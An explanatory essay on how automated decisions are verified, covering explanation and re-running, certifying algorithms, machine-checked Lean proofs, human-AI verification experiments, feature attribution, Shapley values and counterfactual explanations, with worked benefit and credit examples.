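# Explanation and Reproduction as Ways of Verifying Automated Decisions

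## What is being checked when an automated decision is verified

Computers now make, or largely determine, many decisions that people once made, such as whether a bank lends, how much food assistance a household receives, and which tax returns an inspector opens. When a person or institution has authorised a system to do this, the result is a *delegated decision*. Nobody reviews most of these decisions. But if a refused borrower complains or a regulator asks about past cases, someone has to establish whether the system decided properly. This work is *verification*, and whoever does it is the *verifier*, who may be the person affected by the decision, an auditor, a regulator or a court. Verification is always relative to a standard, because what satisfies a claimant may not satisfy a judge.

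Verifiers usually get an explanation, a reproduction, or both. An *explanation* is an account of why the system reached this decision in this case. *Reproduction* (a re-run, or replay) means executing the decision again under stated conditions and comparing the result with the retained record. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) treats the two as separate ways to verify a decision and gives an example of each without the other. A bank might have a true account of why it refused a mortgage but lack the old system needed to re-run the case. Or it might re-run its money-laundering checks perfectly and still not know why the system escalated a case.

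Explanation has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) use the word for the reasons behind a particular outcome, not for a general description of how a system works. An explanation should let an observer tell how far a given input influenced the result by answering at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, or why two similar cases came out differently. It must also be a *faithful explanation*, one that describes what actually produced the decision, because systems, like people, can produce plausible reasons that played no part in it.

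### Three separate questions

"Properly" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence at all for another.

- Process: did the authorised system produce this result from the recorded inputs?
- Rule: did the result follow the governing rule?
- Correctness: was the result right?

Publishing a rule does not show that a particular decision followed it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that a traveller pulled aside for a search may know the selection rule and still wonder whether she was selected under the rule or by an official's choice. They propose procedural regularity, under which an institution announces its rules and applies them consistently in every case. This requires that the same policy decide every case, that the institution fix and record the policy before it knows whom the policy will affect, that each decision be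 reproducible from the policy and the inputs, and that no interested party control any random numbers used.

Reproduction is one part of that guarantee, and Kroll and colleagues state explicitly that even the full guarantee does not make the policy a good one. An office can apply a bad rule with perfect regularity. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to their article, Kim (2017) argues that technical constraints on the decision process cannot guarantee that bias is absent, because its causes often lie in wider social processes rather than in the code.

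The standard for a correct result depends on the decision. A benefit award is correct if it is the amount the law gives on the true facts. The correctness of a diagnosis depends on whether the patient has the disease, which no statute settles. For decisions like this, verifiers need *outcome evidence*, meaning evidence about whether decisions turn out right, such as trials, follow-up data or a hand count of ballots. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic tool whose use can be justified by figures showing that it reduces deaths, without an account of any single decision. These figures are of little use to a patient with a complaint, because they can't establish blame for a particular decision.

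### A worked example

Take an invented benefit. The monthly payment is 600 minus 0.3 times the claimant's monthly income:

payment = 600 − 0.3 × income

A claimant with an income of 1,500 should get 600 − 450 = 150. The table shows three ways this can go wrong. Her real income is 1,500 in all three.

| Fault | Income on record | Payment made | Payment due | Result of a re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
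| Wrong income | 1,700 | 90 | 150 | 90 |
| Wrong payment | 1,500 | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| Wrong rate | 1,500 | 150 | 225 | 150 |

In the wrong-income case, a clerk entered the claimant's income as 1,700. The program calculated her payment correctly from that figure, 600 − 510 = 90, and an auditor who reruns it from the stored record will always get 90. The claimant is still paid 60 too little every month. A letter explaining that she gets 90 because her income is 1,700 helps her far more than the rerun, because she knows what she earns and can spot the error with hardly any arithmetic and no access to the program.

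In the wrong-payment case, the rule applied to the record gives 150, but 120 reached the claimant's account. Perhaps someone overwrote the figure, or an old version of the program was still running. A re-run returns 150, which does not match the retained payment, so the auditor knows that something other than the authorised process produced the 120, though not what. An explanation is a less dependable way to find the error. A letter that sets out the whole calculation lets the claimant repeat it and catch the mistake, but one that says only that her income reduced the payment is plausible and gives her no sign that 120 is wrong.

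The wrong rate is the hardest error to catch. The statute sets the rate at 0.25, so she should get 600 − 375 = 225, but the programmer wrote 0.3, which underpays every recipient by 5 for every 100 of income. Every re-run returns 150 and matches the record, so an auditor who took the match as proof of a lawful payment would approve the error. An explanation that states the rate reveals the error only to someone who compares it with the statute. A claimant who trusts the office to know the law will check her income, find it correct and stop there.

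Strictly speaking, using the wrong income also breaks the law, because the statute bases the benefit on what people earn, not what a clerk typed. It counts here as a failure of correctness because a verifier checking the rule takes the recorded inputs as given. How a verifier classifies such errors matters a good deal in practice.

The formula has a real counterpart in the US food benefit formerly called food stamps. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026), a household receives the maximum benefit for its size minus 30% of its net monthly income. Anyone can check that rate against the law, because it appears in the U.S. Code (*7 USC 2017*). The same provision requires agencies to round down to the whole dollar. If a programmer got a detail like that wrong, every re-run would produce the same wrong result, and the error could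 go unnoticed for years.

The income figure used in SNAP also depends on several rules. Federal law excludes loans and most payments to third parties, among other things, and then allows deductions. A household of three in the 48 contiguous states with $1,500 a month in wages and no other income deducts 20% of earnings ($300) and a standard $217, which leaves $983 before any deductions for childcare or shelter. A re-run that takes the stored $983 as its input leaves the rules that produced it unchecked. The wages need a separate check. State agencies must verify a household's gross income before certifying the household, according to the federal payment-accuracy page *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*.

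### Who is checking, and how much authority the system has

A SNAP claimant wants her own benefit amount to be right. The US Department of Agriculture, which runs the programme with the states, also wants to know how accurately each state pays benefits overall, so it uses samples. States review about 50,000 case files a year in total, and the department reviews about half of those again, looking for overpayments and underpayments, FOX 5 NY reports. The overall error rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, according to department figures reported by Grocery Dive, a trade publication. That is high for a benefit whose last step is one subtraction, but this rate does not distinguish bad inputs from misapplied rules.

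USDA says that under the new rules, states with error rates of 6% or more will have to cover 5%, 10% or 15% of their benefit costs, in most cases as soon as October 2027. A state could stay well below 6% while a particular household kept getting the wrong amount, and the state's low error rate would not help that household.

Han builds this dependence into a definition. Every check has a verifier, an evidentiary standard and an audit lag, which is the time between the decision and the check. The authority that an institution has delegated calls for a certain amount of verification, and the evidence it has kept can support a certain amount. Han's term for the shortfall is the Verifiability Gap:

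gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

The gap does not depend on whether the decision was accurate or fair. A bank can refuse a loan for good reasons and still be unable to show that it did. The formula is a loose measurement. Han proposes counting both sides in bits of information, but concedes that an institution could store many bits unrelated to the decision and be unable to reconstruct anything. The formula is more useful for showing that the requirement can rise while the technology stays the same.

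Han distinguishes four levels of authority. A system may assist, recommend, act with approval, or act autonomously. Credit software that only summarises an applicant's file leaves the decision with a human reviewer, who can answer for it. If the bank lets the same software refuse the loan, the bank must be able to support the refusal from whatever records survive. Similarly, a caseworker at the benefit office who has to approve the payment of 90 has a chance to notice that 1,700 looks odd. If the program pays directly, nobody has that chance until the claimant opens the letter.

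### Learned models and agents

The invented formula is unusually easy to check because one line of arithmetic both explains the payment and shows how to recalculate it. A claimant with the right letter can check the reason and repeat the calculation at home. Many current systems cannot be checked so easily.

In a *learned model*, nobody writes in a rate such as 0.3. A machine-learning program derives the decision rule from data, sometimes in ways that no human can explain. Kroll and colleagues observe that the source code then shows the learning method but not the resulting rule. Because there may be no single rate to compare with the statute, the verifier has to ask instead whether the model stays within limits set by law, for example that gender should play no part in a loan decision. Leaving gender out of the inputs does not guarantee this, because, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn,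 a model can reconstruct such traits from data about people's shopping.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues think a system's decision can be explained without following every step inside the machine, just as a person can be asked for reasons without tracing signals through their neurons. An investigator can change one input, hold the others fixed and see whether the output changes. The answers are local to each case, so payment history may account for one applicant's refusal and low income for another's. These tests involve re-running the system, so they require the model and the inputs of the case. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore advise designers to store data from each decision.

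The result of a re-run can also depend on when it is done. *Current reproducibility* means that today's system gives the same result each time someone runs it, and *historical reproducibility* means that someone can recover a past decision today. For example, SNAP deductions change every October, so a program that holds only the new table can return the same answer all day but the wrong one for a payment made in September. Kroll and colleagues note that some learned models change more often, updating after every decision.

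An *AI agent* is even less like the formula. It is a system built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. It breaks a goal into steps, calls tools such as databases, and revises its plan as results come back. Its operator may not know in advance which records it will consult. An agent calculating the claimant's benefit might take her income from payroll data on one run and from a tax return on the next, and arrive at 150 both times. To compare the two runs, a verifier needs the *execution trace*, the ordered record of inputs, tool calls, returned data and intermediate outputs that led to the decision.

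*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) shows that an agent can repeat a decision without repeating the steps that led to it, and can repeat the steps without repeating the decision. The study used 2,957 recorded runs of agents on synthetic compliance and data-operations tasks, and compared the final decisions, the set of tools called and the order of the calls. On the data tasks, one configuration repeated its decision across all trials in 84% of cases but its sequence of tools in only 26%. In some compliance cases, the agent called the same tools in the same order but reached a different decision. In one example, the agent gave a case the same label each time but looked up different things and made different calls to escalate it. Because the tasks are artificial and both percentages come from a single configuration, they are a poor guide to how often a working bank's agent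 would vary. An auditor who is told that an agent's decisions are reproducible still has to ask whether that covers the final answer, the tools or their order.

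## Explanations that let a person check the answer

A verifier who can check an answer directly has less need to know how the system reached it. The benefit letter that stated the claimant's income allowed this kind of check. A *certificate* is information that comes with an answer and lets someone check it without solving the problem again. If an explanation works as a certificate, the verifier can establish that the answer is right for the recorded inputs without re-running the system or trusting it.

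### Certifying algorithms

Programmers can design software so that its output can be checked. A *certifying algorithm* produces a certificate, or witness, along with each output, and a much simpler program called a checker tests it. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, a 2013 paper, explains that users can rely on any output the checker accepts, whereas with an ordinary program they generally can't tell whether a bug has corrupted the output.

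Suppose an office has to divide six inspectors between a north site and a south site. Six pairs have a conflict of interest and must not work at the same site: Adams and Brown, Brown and Clark, Clark and Davis, Davis and Evans, Brown and Ford, and Davis and Ford. The inspectors and their conflicts form a *graph*, in which each inspector is a point and each conflict is a line (edge) between two points. If a valid division exists, the graph is *bipartite*, and the division is a two-colouring.

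The program reports that a division exists and assigns Brown and Davis to the south site and everyone else to the north. To check this, a person goes through the six conflicts and confirms that each pair is split between the sites. She doesn't need to know how the program found the division.

Now Adams and Evans declare a conflict too. The program reports that no division exists, and gives as its certificate a ring of five people, each of whom has a conflict with the next: Adams, Brown, Clark, Davis, Evans and back to Adams. If Adams goes north, Brown must go south, Clark north, Davis south and Evans north, which puts Evans with Adams. They also end up together if Adams goes south. The same thing happens in any ring with an odd number of people. So instead of trying all 64 ways to assign six people to two sites, the checker only has to confirm that the conflicts are on the list, that the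 ring closes and that its length is odd.

The program can always supply one certificate or the other. It assigns one inspector to a site, assigns everyone in conflict with her to the other site, and repeats this step for each person it assigns. If anyone is left unassigned, it starts again with one of them. If it finds a conflict between two people at the same site, it traces the chain of conflicts back from each of them until the two chains meet. The chains and the new conflict together form an odd ring. A sound checker will reject any wrong answer caused by a bug in this search.

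*GraphTrials* (2024) gives McConnell and colleagues' general definition. For an input x, an output y and a witness w, the checker evaluates a test W(x, y, w). If the test is true, y must be the correct output for x, and this implication must have a simple proof. The check must also be easy. According to *A proof system for graph (non)-isomorphism verification* (2021), McConnell and colleagues would prefer the check's running time to grow only in proportion to the size of the material checked, and they suggest that every algorithm should be certifying.

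Certificates can also support a claim that no better answer exists. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* uses the greatest common divisor as its example. Suppose a program reports that the largest number dividing both 84 and 30 is 6, and adds that 6 = 3 × 30 − 84. A person can check by division that 6 goes into both. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, which is 6, so no common divisor can be larger.

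A failed check rules out only the proposed answer. If the program had sent Brown and Clark to the same site, its division would be wrong, but a valid one would still exist. The checker could also have a bug, although *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) points out that checkers are simple enough for their correctness to be evident, and also verifies them formally. Missing or wrong input is a bigger risk. If nobody recorded the conflict between Adams and Evans, the first division would pass every check even though it puts them together.

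The certificate also does not show where the answer came from. A clerk could have drawn up the division by hand, against office policy, and it would still pass. The certificate also reveals where everyone works, which can be avoided with zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique.

### When only "yes" has an easy proof

Some problems have a simple certificate for one answer but not for the other. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a system that reports whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. If the system answers yes and draws the path, a person can check that the line never crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. If the line does cross a wall, she knows only that this path fails, because another might exist.

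Proving that a maze has no path from entrance to exit takes more work than proving that it has one. The system could shade every square reachable from the entrance. If the exit is unshaded and walls run along the whole boundary of the shaded area, there is no path. But checking that boundary in a large maze can take about as long as solving the maze.

The inspectors' problem also becomes one-sided if the office opens a third site. The verifier can still check a proposed assignment easily by going through the same list of conflicts. But nobody has found a short certificate that works for every "no", as the odd ring does with two sites. Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to problems like this one, where a solution may take exponentially long to find but is quick to check.

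This asymmetry matters because people who ask for a check have usually been told "no". If a benefit office tells a claimant that she qualifies for none of its schemes, she can check that only if the letter names, for each scheme, a condition she doesn't meet. Like the failed path, a statement that the system searched and found nothing doesn't let her check the answer.

Claims that an option is the best are even harder to check. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where a system must pick the exit with the shortest path. They expect that drawing only the path to the chosen exit would help people little, while drawing the shortest path to each exit would help a good deal. Even those drawings would not prove that no shorter path exists.

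### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof is a certificate too, since it lets readers confirm a theorem they could not have discovered. But research proofs are hard to check because they are long and leave out steps that specialists can fill in. OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems in February 2026 and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

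*Lean* is a programming language in which an author writes a theorem and its proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. A small part of the software, called the kernel, does the checking, so the reader has to trust the kernel but not the person or AI that wrote the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results, Business Standard reported in *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Techno-Science reported in *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, which left readers to check the rest by reading the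 prose.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated a central argument and a construction used in two derived papers, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company also revised fourteen others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought it should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof.

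The share with Lean versions was still about 42% in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the proofs that nobody had yet checked in Lean.

Lean's software can fail. The release notes for Lean (2026) record a fix on 28 July for a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, had exploited the bug. Such bugs are a reason to run a proof through more than one checker, although separate checkers can have bugs too.

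A correct kernel does not check whether the formal statement is the one the author intended. In 2022, a reader noticed that a problem in OpenAI's Lean material had f where it should have had g. Polu (2022), replying in the Lean community's chat, agreed that the slip had made the problem much easier. The proof was valid, but only for the easier problem. The benefit program with the wrong rate had the same kind of fault. Someone who understands both the formal statement and the intended one has to compare them, which is usually far less work than reading the proof.

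A Lean proof can also match the intended theorem and differ from the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with a school-level example. The theorem is that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Substituting x = 0 easily refutes this, since the expression equals 1 but the factorisation gives −1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. The theorem was true, but the user's argument was still wrong, so anyone who took Lean's acceptance as a check on that argument would have been misled.

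Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in a much more important case, OpenAI's announced solution of the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down after a finite time, and OpenAI claims to have proved that they can. At one step the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, so the Lean theorem assumes more and is weaker. At another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

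Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, a mathematician who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean proof, but one who wants to use the four-derivative bound has to check the paper.

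Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no computer can solve in all cases. Because their claim is about all possible texts, it does not prevent a competent reader from settling what a particular theorem means.

### Why many explanations fail to improve decisions

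Fok and Weld apply the idea of a certificate to people who take advice from AI systems. In the experiments they review, a system recommends an answer, sometimes with an explanation, and a person makes the final decision. The goal is *complementary performance*, in which the person and the system together do better than either alone. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help achieve this only to the extent that they let the person verify the recommendation.

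They illustrate the gain with a system that classifies images correctly only 10% of the time but supplies explanations that let people recognise every correct answer. A person accepts those and works out the rest alone. If the system's accuracy is a and the person's is h, then

team accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

Suppose a system is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let a person recognize its wrong answers and replace them with their own. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would then be right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time, and someone who is right half the time alone would be right 55% of the time. If they couldn't tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, both would do better to ignore it.

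Fok and Weld tested their theory against 29 entries from published studies, each pairing a task with a type of explanation:

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Team beat both person and AI | Ambiguous | No such gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three ambiguous entries, the teams outperformed both the person alone and the system alone, but they also did so when people saw only the system's recommendation and confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing.

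The table fits the theory perfectly, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, in a review of results that others had already published. The tasks also differed in many other ways, and some studies supply two entries. The table is best read as a record of research up to 2023.

The form of an explanation matters less than whether a person can use it to check the answer. Fok and Weld compare two systems that both highlight text. When asked where Albert Einstein was born, the first highlights a sentence in a trusted source saying that he was born in Ulm, which is enough to confirm the answer. The second classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The highlighted words may well have produced the classification, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A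 person would have to read the whole review to find that out, so the explanation saves no work.

A correct answer can also come with a bad explanation. A person who notices that the explanation is bad may reject the answer, and if she doesn't, she still has to solve the problem from the beginning.

Fok and Weld conclude, more controversially, that faithfulness is less important than verifiability for a single isolated decision. Suppose that a system recognises a maze it has seen before, recalls the right exit and only then draws a path to it. The system did not use the path to reach its answer, but the path still proves that the answer is correct. Fok and Weld note that people do something similar when they reach an answer by intuition and then construct an argument for it.

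This argument is persuasive when the verifier wants to know whether the answer is correct, but it fails when she wants to know whether the decision was made for permissible reasons. A bank could refuse a woman a loan because of her sex and then truthfully write that her income is below its minimum. She can confirm both figures, but the letter omits the unlawful reason. Fok and Weld limit their claim to decision-making performance and accept that explanations may be better suited to auditing, finding faults in a model and complying with regulation.

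### Experiments with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports one of the five successes in the table. The researchers measured *overreliance* as the share of a system's wrong answers that people accept. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that people in those experiments had little reason to check the explanations because checking took about as much effort as doing the task.

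Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. The mazes measured 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right exactly 80% of the time, close to people's 83.5% accuracy in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw the path to it, either drawn on the maze or written as directions ("left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

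The five studies involved 731 people in all, because some of the comparisons reused participants from earlier studies.

| Study | People compared | What varied | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw a drawn path | The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes only |
| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Drawn path or written directions | Overreliance was lower with the drawn path in medium and large mazes |
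| 3 | 286 (31 new) | How visible the error was | Overreliance was 0% when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 for each correct maze | The larger bonus reduced overreliance |
| 5 | 76 | Price of getting an explanation | People gave up more pay for drawn paths than for written ones, and more in medium mazes than in small ones |

In the first study, the estimated effect of the drawn path was 1.74 in the largest mazes (95% credible interval 0.889 to 2.76) and 0.916 in medium mazes (95% credible interval −0.305 to 2.08). These are estimates from a statistical model, not percentage points. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction in the medium mazes as well, but the data there were compatible with no effect. The benefit in the largest mazes appeared again in the fourth study.

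The written directions described the same path as the drawing. Anyone could have checked them, but only by tracing each word through the maze. People who received them accepted wrong answers about as often as people who received no explanation. An explanation that can be checked is therefore of little use if checking it is tedious. The bonus also affected how often people accepted wrong answers, which suggests that overreliance is partly a choice about effort.

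The striking 0% result in the third study comes from an exploratory comparison with only 15 people in the blue-path group. All the experiments also favoured explanations because the stakes were low, participants practised with feedback first, and the simulated AI's mistake always appeared as a visible crossing of a wall. When a real system is wrong, the error can be much harder to see in its explanation.

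Language models usually explain themselves in prose, so the written directions are the closer comparison. Fok and Weld's table has mixed results for prose. Written rationales helped people with trivia questions and questions about Wikipedia, where they could check facts, but not with stock-price predictions or multiple-choice questions about long documents. In two other studies with multiple-choice questions, people could question the system interactively, and the person and system together did better than either alone. However, interaction often takes more time and effort. We can't tell from these studies how often people catch the errors of 2026 models, which may produce much more convincing arguments for wrong answers.

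### Why most predictions have no certificate

A maze contains everything needed to determine which exit is right, but a loan application does not show whether the borrower will repay. Fok and Weld imagine two applications with identical details. A system predicts that both applicants are unlikely to default, but one of them does. Any explanation based on the applications would be the same in both cases, so it could not prove the prediction right in one and wrong in the other.

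Predictions of whether someone will commit another crime have the same problem. Age may correlate with reoffending across many people, but it does not determine what one person will do. When the decision is a refusal, even waiting may not show whether it was correct, because a bank that turns an applicant down never observes whether she would have repaid the loan.

In medicine the disease is often already present and a further test may find it, but an explanation of the diagnosis does not replace that test. An explanation that highlights part of a scan can discredit a diagnosis more easily than it can confirm one. Fok and Weld describe a system that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor who sees this has good reason to distrust the diagnosis, although the patient could still have cancer. If the system highlights a suspicious shadow inside the lung,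 the doctor knows where to look but still has to judge whether it is a tumour.

Most explanations in these fields list the inputs that contributed most to the result. Even a faithful list shows how the model arrived at its prediction but not whether the prediction is true. To check whether a model's risk estimates are accurate, a verifier needs to know the outcomes of many cases.

Parts of these decisions can still have certificates. If a bank publishes a rule that it lends only to people who earn at least 20,000 a year, anyone can confirm from a payslip showing 18,000 a year that an applicant falls short. If the bank refuses her because a model estimates her risk of default at 14%, she can check the income that went into the model, but she has no comparable way to check the 14%.

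## Explanations that state a system's reasons

A refused applicant who can't check a bank's 14% risk estimate can still ask what produced it. The bank might tell her how much each input added to the estimate, which is *feature attribution*, or describe a change to her application that would have got her the loan, which is a *counterfactual explanation*. If a language model made the decision, the bank might pass on the reasons the model wrote. If they are faithful, these explanations can help a verifier find out whether the bank used the right facts and only permissible factors, but they don't prove that the refusal was correct.

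An invented credit model is simple enough to work through by hand. It uses credit utilisation (the percentage of her available credit that the applicant has drawn) and the number of payments she has missed:

score = 0.02 × utilisation + 0.3 × missed payments

The bank refuses anyone who scores 2.0 or more. An applicant with utilisation of 70 and three missed payments scores 1.4 + 0.9 = 2.3, so the bank refuses her.

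### Feature attribution

Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs that produced it. It needs a point of comparison, because the refused applicant's missed payments can only have added to her score relative to a different record. The comparison is usually with a reference applicant or an average over many of them. The table compares her with two possible references.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Added by utilisation | Added by missed payments | Total added |
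|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation 30, none missed | 0.6 | 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Utilisation 10, none missed | 0.2 | 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 | 2.1 |

Missed payments rank first against one reference and utilisation against the other, although the model, applicant and decision are the same. Both rankings are faithful. If a letter lists missed payments as the main reason but doesn't name the reference, the applicant can't tell what the ranking means.

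The division is easy here because the score is a plain sum. Suppose the bank also adds 0.5 for anyone who has both utilisation above 50 and a missed payment, which raises her score to 2.8. If we start from the reference applicant, with utilisation of 30, and change one input at a time, changing utilisation first adds 0.8. Changing it after adding the missed payment adds 1.3, because it also triggers the extra 0.5.

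The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing out the gains from cooperation, settles this by averaging over every possible order. Utilisation gets (0.8 + 1.3) / 2 = 1.05, and missed payments get (0.9 + 1.4) / 2 = 1.15. Together they make 2.2, exactly the difference between the two scores. For n inputs, the contribution of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

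The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values, so the last bracket is the change in score when j also takes the applicant's value. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, is based on this formula. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) explain in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP takes its reference from the distribution of the training data, whereas Integrated Gradients, another common method, usually uses a single example as its reference.

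### Why an attribution may not show what to change

An applicant who learns that utilisation added 0.8 to her score will naturally assume that lowering her utilisation would help. She is right in the invented model, but may be wrong in a more flexible one.

Two models can produce the same attribution even when they support opposite advice. Suppose a learned model replaces the term 0.02 × utilisation with a bent line that rises from 0.6 at a utilisation of 30 to 2.0 at 60, then falls to 1.4 at 70. The applicant still scores 2.3, and the contributions against the reference with a utilisation of 30 are still 0.8 and 0.9. But cutting her utilisation to 60 would raise her score to 2.9 under the new model and lower it to 2.1 under the original formula.

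Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any complete and linear method, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients. *Complete* means that the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the average output for the reference. *Linear* means that if a model is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, then each input's contribution depends only on that input's term. If the class of models is flexible enough to include bent lines like the one above, then for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model in the class has both.

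Therefore, nobody can reliably tell from the attribution alone whether raising an input would raise or lower the output. A test for this has two success rates, one for models where the output rises and one for models where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the two worst-case rates add up to at most 1, the same total as tossing a coin.

The result does not apply to linear models such as the original credit formula. It also describes the worst case, and real networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the attributions against what happened when they varied the inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Some cruder methods did better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The researchers advise deciding exactly what one wants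 to know and then running the model many times with altered inputs. A bank can therefore re-run its model with changed inputs to answer an applicant's question that a list of contributions leaves open.

### When methods disagree

Common attribution methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often run into disagreements between explanations. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

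Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes as an input changes. In the credit model it is 0.02 for a point of utilisation and 0.3 for a missed payment, so missed payments rank first whatever the reference. The Shapley value puts utilisation first when the reference has a utilisation of 10. Both rankings can be right, because the gradient measures the effect of one more unit and the Shapley value measures the effect of the whole difference from the reference. An auditor with two conflicting rankings should check what each one measures before concluding that either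 is false.

Retraining a model can also change the ranking. *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint by three independent researchers, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), examines closely correlated inputs, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. A model can rely on either one with little loss of accuracy. The researchers say that in 20 retrainings with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the rest. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

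They also prove that when inputs are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and cover every input. The proof is short. If one model relies more on income and an equally good one relies more on the debt ratio, faithful rankings of the two must differ. They propose averaging the attributions of at least 25 models and reporting a tie when the inputs are interchangeable.

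Caraker and colleagues conclude that a refusal letter naming income as the main factor is a coin flip. That conclusion is too strong for a verifier examining one past decision. Their measure of importance covers a whole dataset, not one applicant, and the bank used one particular model to refuse the applicant. A ranking of factors can be true of that model even if another training run would have produced a different ranking. An average over 25 models mostly describes models that had no part in the decision. The instability matters much more to anyone who reads the ranking as a fact about borrowers in general.

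### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses an applicant a loan because she earns £30,000 a year, and tells her it would have lent to her if she earned £45,000. In the paper's general form, the explanation is that a system returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on. If those values had been v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged, it would have returned p′.

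Many such statements can be true of one decision. Ideally, according to Wachter and colleagues, a counterfactual alters the values as little as possible, and they call the result the *closest possible world*. In symbols, if x is the actual application and d measures the distance between two applications, the task is to find the x′ that

minimises d(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) = approve

The refused applicant can get below 2.0 in at least three ways:

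| Utilisation | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (actual) | 3 (actual) | 2.30 | Refuse |
| 54 | 3 | 1.98 | Approve |
| 70 | 1 | 1.70 | Approve |
| 69 | 2 | 1.98 | Approve |

The bank could truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with utilisation of 54, or that she would have got it with only one missed payment. The two statements don't conflict, because each changes only one input.

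Which change is smallest depends on how the bank measures distance. If one missed payment counts the same as 5 points of utilisation, the last row is closest, at a distance of 6. If it counts the same as 20 points, the second row is closest, at a distance of 16. A counterfactual needs no reference applicant, but the bank must choose how to weigh missed payments against utilisation, because the credit model does not specify this.

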